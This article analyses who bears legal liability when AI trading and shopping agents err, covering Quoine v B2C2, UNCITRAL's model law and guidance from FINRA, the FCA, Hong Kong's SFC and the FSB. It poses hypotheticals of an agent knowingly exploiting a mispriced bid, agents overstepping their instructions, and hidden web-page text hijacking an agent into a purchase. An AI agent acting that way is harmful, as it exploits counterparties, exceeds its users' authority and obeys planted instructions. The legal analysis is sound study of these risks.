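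The uniform act's special rule on errors covers mistakes a person makes when dealing with someone else's program, but not mistakes made by the person's own program. Suppose a shopper orders 11 lamps from a shop's website by mistake, and the site gives her no chance to correct the number. She can undo the order if she reports the error promptly, returns the lamps and has not benefited from them. If her own AI agent orders the 11 lamps by mistake, the rule does not cover her, because she did not make the error herself. She has to rely on the ordinary law of mistake, which is harder to use.

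In 2024 UNCITRAL, the United Nations body for trade law, adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting. It lets the parties to a contract agree how to attribute a system's actions. Otherwise, an action is attributed to the person who uses the system to carry it out. The other party cannot rely on an action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it.

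If a shop's agent sells 60-dollar lamps for 60 cents, a dealer who orders 500 of them would struggle to argue that he thought the price was genuine. At 45 dollars, he could reasonably have thought the lamps were on sale, and the shop would have to deliver. The model law has no force until a country enacts it, and a country can leave out the part on unexpected actions.

### Ether at 250 times the market price

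The leading case on trades between programs is *Quoine v B2C2*, which Singapore's Court of Appeal decided in February 2020. Quoine ran a crypto exchange and traded on it using a program that supplied many of the orders. In April 2017 its staff changed some security settings but forgot to update that program, which stopped posting new orders for trades between ether and bitcoin.

With few orders left, the exchange's software calculated that two customers who had borrowed to trade no longer had enough collateral. It closed their positions by buying ether for them at the best price available. The only offers came from B2C2, a trading firm whose program offered ether at 10 bitcoin each, about 250 times the market rate of about 0.04. B2C2 received more than 3,000 bitcoin for ether worth about 12.

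Quoine noticed the next day and reversed the trades. But its terms described a filled order as irreversible, and B2C2 sued for breach of contract. Quoine argued that the contracts were void from the start because of a mistake. Under Singapore law, one side's mistake can make a contract void if it concerns a fundamental term and the other side actually knew of it. A court can also set a contract aside on fairness grounds if the other side should have known of the mistake and behaved unconscionably.

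Software cannot have knowledge in the legal sense, so the judges had to decide whose knowledge counted. Both programs were deterministic, meaning they always responded to the same inputs in the same way. The majority therefore looked at what B2C2's programmer, Maxime Boonen, was thinking from when he wrote the program until the trades took place. They asked whether he knew, or should have known, that only somebody acting under a mistake would accept the 10-bitcoin price, and whether he meant to exploit that mistake.

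Boonen had chosen the price as a precaution for times when the program could not see enough orders to calculate a normal one. The majority found no knowledge of the kind Quoine needed to prove. They also held that the two customers had been mistaken about how the exchange would work, not about the terms of the trades. Quoine lost the contract claim four judges to one.

The dissenting judge, Lord Mance, would have set the trades aside. He thought that any reasonable trader who learned of them would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong, and that B2C2 should not profit merely because no person was watching. The majority's approach gives traders more certainty, since a trade stands unless somebody set out to exploit an error. But it also favours the side whose programmer thought least about what might go wrong on the other side.

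### When nobody programmed the trade

Boonen had typed in the price that caused the dispute, but an AI agent may choose a price that nobody considered beforehand. The trial judge in *Quoine* expressly left open how the law should treat software that could be said to have a mind of its own.

Suppose an investor tells her agent to sell ten crypto tokens, worth 40 dollars each, for the best price it can get, and goes to bed. During a fault, another firm's program offers 10,000 dollars for each token, and her agent sells all ten. The agent's log contains the sentence "This bid is probably an error, so sell before the exchange corrects it."

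| Whose knowledge counts | What the evidence shows | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| The investor's | She was asleep | The sale stands |
| The model developer's | Nobody there had heard of the token | The sale stands |
| The agent's, treated as hers | The log identifies the error | The buyer can probably undo it |
| A reasonable trader's | The price was 250 times too high | The buyer can probably undo it |

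Looking only at the investor's knowledge stays closest to *Quoine*, since she gave the instruction, but it means that the less she supervises her agent, the more likely she is to keep its windfalls. Looking at the developer's knowledge instead would be even worse, because the developer is not a party to the sale and has no influence over this particular trade.

A rule that treats investors as knowing what the log contains would remove the advantage of not reading it. In many circumstances, companies already have to answer for what their employees know. However, a model's written reasoning may not reflect what led to its decision. The rule would also reward people for keeping no logs, which would make every other kind of supervision harder.

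Another approach is to treat the software as a legal agent, as Samir Chopra and Laurence White proposed in *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2011). An outsider could then hold a principal only to deals within her agent's actual or apparent authority. This would help her most when her own agent makes the mistake. If it offered the tokens for 16 cents each, a buyer could hardly believe that she had authorised the price. But the software could not pay compensation for exceeding its authority, as a human agent might have to.

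Lord Mance's approach seems the most practical for AI agents, because a court can compare a price with the market without working out what a program "knew". It works less well for smaller errors, because a price 250 times too high is obviously a mistake, but one 30 percent too high could come from a mistake or an eager buyer. Exchanges can reduce the uncertainty by publishing in advance how far from the market a price must be before they cancel a trade. American exchanges cancelled thousands of trades after the 2010 crash without establishing what anybody knew.

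### Which rules are binding

Contract law settles disputes between buyer and seller, but regulators can also punish a firm for how it used an agent, even if every trade remains valid. Most of what regulators had published about agents by December 2026 explains existing duties or recommends good practice, so most of the binding rules predate AI agents.

| Source | Status | What it means for agents |
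|---|---|---|
| FINRA Rule 3110 | Binding on American brokers that belong to FINRA | They must have a reasonable system of supervision, including when they use AI |
| FINRA's comments on agents | Not binding | Lists risks and controls to consider |
| Britain's Consumer Duty and senior managers regime | Binding on regulated firms | The firm and its managers remain responsible |
| FCA statement, November 2026 | Guidance on existing duties | Describes what firms should understand and control |
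| The Mills Review | Recommendations to the FCA | Proposes changes, but has no legal force |
| Hong Kong's guidance on agents | Planned | Existing duties apply meanwhile |
| Financial Stability Board's practices | Voluntary | Recommends rules on when agents must seek approval |
| Federal Reserve letter SR 26-2 | Not enforceable | Leaves AI agents out |

The pre-trade checks in America's market access rule and Europe's RTS 6 are also binding, and they apply whether a person or an AI agent chose the trade.

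FINRA, the industry body that oversees American brokers, comes closest to using the language of agency law. *GenAI*, part of its 2026 oversight report, warns that agents may act beyond "the user's actual or intended scope and authority". Actual and intended authority can differ, as when an instruction to buy a share "every time" it falls permits far more purchases than the user meant. FINRA suggests that firms decide where a person should approve actions, track what agents do and restrict what they can do. It does not say who should pay when an agent exceeds its authority.

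Ruppert, a senior FINRA official, writes in *Emerging Trend in GenAI* that FINRA has found its members are beginning to explore agents that devise and execute trading strategies. Ruppert adds that these observations create no new legal requirements. Ignoring Ruppert's suggestions would not break a rule, but it might make it harder for a broker to show that its supervision was reasonable under Rule 3110.

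Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) takes a similar approach. Ropes & Gray (2026) report that it does not intend to introduce rules specific to AI, a position that Parliament's Treasury Committee criticised in January 2026. The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), issued on 24 November, addresses regulated firms, technology companies and social media platforms. *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) explains that a regulated firm and its senior managers stay responsible for a system whether they built it or bought it. They should understand how much autonomy the system has, what risks it creates and how to control those risks as they arise.

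Under the British regime, the regulator can hold a senior manager liable for an error only if it shows that the firm broke a requirement in the manager's area and that she failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it. Suppose an agent at an investment firm moves customers' cash into an unsuitable fund. The manager would have a good defence if she had tested the agent, set limits and acted on early complaints, but a poor one if she had approved it because its supplier called it safe. Even if she had a good defence, the firm might still have to compensate its customers.

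Between those cases, managers have little guidance. Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026) reports Rundle's complaint that the FCA's recent findings on good practice in AI do little to clarify what it expects. Worked examples of what the FCA would and would not accept from a manager would be more useful than more rules, which might not help because reasonable steps for an agent that drafts emails differ from those for one that trades.

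### How closely regulators want firms to watch

Julia Leung, chief executive of Hong Kong's Securities and Futures Commission (SFC), announced on 2 November 2026 that the regulator would write principles-based guidance for more autonomous uses of AI. 金融界's *梁凤仪：香港金融中介机构应用AI规模及速度日渐提升* (2026) reports that Leung considers it impractical for people to review every intermediate step. In her view, firms can first give agents more freedom in low-impact, reversible work such as back-office tasks, while investment advice, portfolio decisions and trade execution need stricter safeguards in proportion to the risk.

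The guidance will draw on trials and on a survey of 20 large financial institutions. 证券时报's *首份AI应用调查，香港证监会划四大监管重点，AI不能替人背锅* (2026) reports that 30 percent of them, or six institutions, already used agents in their business, and another 25 percent, or five, were running pilots. Their main uses included finding information, writing software and some trading-related work. The SFC can already hold a firm to account without the new guidance. Castagnone's *Hong Kong finance sector on the hook to deploy AI responsibly* reports that Leung had earlier said the SFC would look to the licensed firm, "not the AI", for misconduct. The Hong Kong Monetary Authority, which supervises banks, likewise will not accept a bank's excuse that the machine caused a problem, according to The Standard's *Banks need take accountability in using AI says HKMA* (2026).

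The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators internationally, also recommends closer oversight where the risk is higher. Its final guidance of 15 October 2026 calls on firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek a person's approval, according to Reuters' *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026). The FSB dropped the June draft's recommendation to treat AI as "synthetic employees" and instead warned that agents "do not reason like humans" and may interpret goals in unexpected ways.

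The change is sensible. A manager who tells an employee to "cut our cash balance" can usually expect him to leave enough for Friday's wages. An agent may need that condition in writing, and a manager who thought of it as an employee might leave it out. However, the report contains 12 practices that firms "should consider" (Hodge, 2026, *Financial Stability Board sets out 12 'sound practices'*), and the FSB said it did not intend the draft to set an international standard (Orrick, 2026). GFMA (2026), a trade body for large financial firms, had asked the FSB to ensure that the practices did not become prescriptive rules. National regulators could still adopt some of the practices as requirements.

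American bank regulators have left a more visible gap by excluding generative and agentic AI from their new guidance on how banks should test and control their models. The Federal Reserve issued the *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) with two other agencies on 17 April 2026, replacing guidance from 2011. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* quotes the reason for the exclusion, that these kinds of AI are "novel and rapidly evolving".

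The omission matters less than it appears, because the guidance is not enforceable even for the models it covers. The Federal Reserve states that a bank will not face supervisory criticism for departing from it. Sullivan & Cromwell point out that banks should also apply their general risk management to the AI that the guidance leaves out, so agents are not exempt from supervision. But banks lack an agreed way to test an agent. The agencies plan to ask for public comment on the subject but had not done so by July, according to CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026).

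### Technology companies outside the rules

All these duties fall on firms that regulators already supervise, but a company that offers a general-purpose AI agent may not be supervised. The FCA warned that such products could "blur the boundary between regulated and unregulated activity" (quoted in Professional Adviser, *FCA warning on agentic AI*, 2026). A company that calls itself a technology provider still needs authorisation if its agent gives regulated advice, arranges credit or provides payment services.

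A product can cross that line through an update. Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026) notes that an app that at first only presents financial information might later gain functions that need authorisation. For example, if an assistant compares savings accounts in March and starts moving customers' money between them in June, its maker may have become a payment firm. A customer who joined in March might not realise that she now needs to ask what protection she has.

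Adapting this boundary is one of seven priorities that Mills set out for the FCA. The review also proposes monitoring the move to more autonomous systems, building the foundations for agents to deal with financial firms, and giving the FCA its own AI tools to spot risks that no single firm can see. It found the overall framework sound, and no firm that responded wanted to change the senior managers regime. But it warned that the regime and the Consumer Duty will come under increasing pressure as AI acts for firms and customers (Freshfields, 2026). The FCA's board and executives have to decide which proposals to adopt.

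### A firm's agent and a customer's agent

Who bears the loss from an agent's mistake can depend on who was using the agent. Suppose an agent reads "every time" too broadly and buys $7,800 of ROAR instead of $100. The shares then fall 20 percent, so the extra purchases lose $1,540.

| Who uses the agent | Who bears the loss at first | Who might have to repay it |
|---|---|---|
| A trading firm, with its own money | The firm | Its supplier, if their contract provides for it |
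| An investment manager, for a client | The client's account | The manager, if the purchases broke the client's mandate |
| A customer who connects an outside agent to her broker | The customer | The AI company, within the limits of its terms |
| A customer who uses her broker's own agent | The customer | The broker, if it broke a duty to her |

The investment manager's client is the best protected. She has a contract with a regulated firm, which cannot avoid responsibility by blaming its software. She only has to prove that the purchases went beyond what she had allowed, not how the agent failed.

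The customer with an outside agent is in a much weaker position. Her broker received the order through a connection she had approved, and it could not see that the order differed from what she wanted. The AI company could see her instruction, but consumer terms for AI services commonly cap what the company owes. If the cap is a year's subscription at 20 dollars a month, she can recover at most 240 of the 1,540 dollars, and only after showing that the company was at fault.

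A broker that supplies its own agent is more like the investment manager. If the agent recommends a trade, American rules that require brokers to act in a retail customer's best interest could apply. The broker may argue that the customer chose the strategy and the software only carried it out. That argument is stronger if the customer told the agent to buy at a certain price than if the customer told it to "grow my savings".

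Payments can have more protection than trades. American law caps a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use of a credit card at 50 dollars. But use is unauthorised only if the person who used the card lacked actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder received no benefit. A shopper who gave her agent the card and received the wrong lamp would probably meet neither condition. She would have a better claim if a stranger's hidden text on a web page made the agent buy him a gift card, though it is unclear how a law written about a "person" using a card applies to software.

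Albu reports that the FCA has asked payment firms to consider whether to accept instructions from agents, and what liabilities they would take on if they did. Some may refuse, as Amazon has refused shopping agents. The FCA also advises consumers to check what protection they have before using an agent, according to Business Quarter. Mills found that 26 percent of British adults trust general-purpose AI tools for financial advice, often without knowing how little protection they would have.

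### Should the user bear the loss?

One argument for leaving losses with the user is that the user also keeps the profits. If an AI company refunded every losing trade, a customer could tell her agent to make a 1,000-dollar bet with an equal chance of doubling or losing the money. She would keep her winnings and have her losses refunded, so each bet would earn her 500 dollars on average at the company's expense. Refunding only the agent's mistakes would lead to constant disputes, because a bad decision and bad luck can look the same for years.

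The user also chooses the agent, writes the instructions and decides whether to approve each trade. A broker that had to pay for misunderstandings it could not see would either stop accepting outside agents or charge every customer more, so that careful users paid for losses caused by careless ones.

The argument for moving losses to companies is that they can prevent them most cheaply. Suppose 150,000 customers use a broker's agent, and an ambiguity in how it reads instructions costs 1 percent of them 500 dollars each, or 750,000 dollars in total. The broker could prevent this by spending 100,000 dollars on a step that asks customers what they meant. It will add the step if it has to pay for the losses. If customers pay instead, each faces an expected loss of only 5 dollars, too little to justify an evening of testing, and the broker saves 100,000 dollars by leaving the step out.

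Companies also set the defaults, can spread a rare large loss over many accounts, and see failures across all their customers, while each customer sees only her own. Insurance might help them spread such losses, but American Banker cites a report that standard policies left significant gaps in coverage while American lawsuits over generative AI grew 978 percent between 2021 and 2025. General consumer law offers little help with trading losses. The European Union's 2024 product liability directive treats software as a product, but it covers injuries, damaged property and lost data, not money lost on a bad trade.

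These arguments apply to different losses, so dividing losses by cause is more attractive than either extreme. A customer who authorised a risky strategy should bear its market losses. If the broker promised to block orders above 500 dollars and let through one for 5,000, the broker should pay, because only the broker could enforce the limit. Signed records of what the customer authorised, like those in Google's payment protocol, would make such a breach easy to prove.

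Responsibility for losses from unclear instructions and planted text is harder to assign. A company that knows its agent often misreads a phrase should either ask the customer what she means or pay for the resulting loss, but a customer who dismisses the question has a weaker claim. With planted text, the thief can rarely be sued, and both the customer and the company may have acted reasonably. Capping the customer's share of the loss, as with stolen credit cards, would give companies a strong reason to improve their defences while leaving her some reason to be careful. Harm to outsiders needs separate treatment, since tenants who paid inflated rents had no contract with the software's supplier and had to rely on antitrust law.
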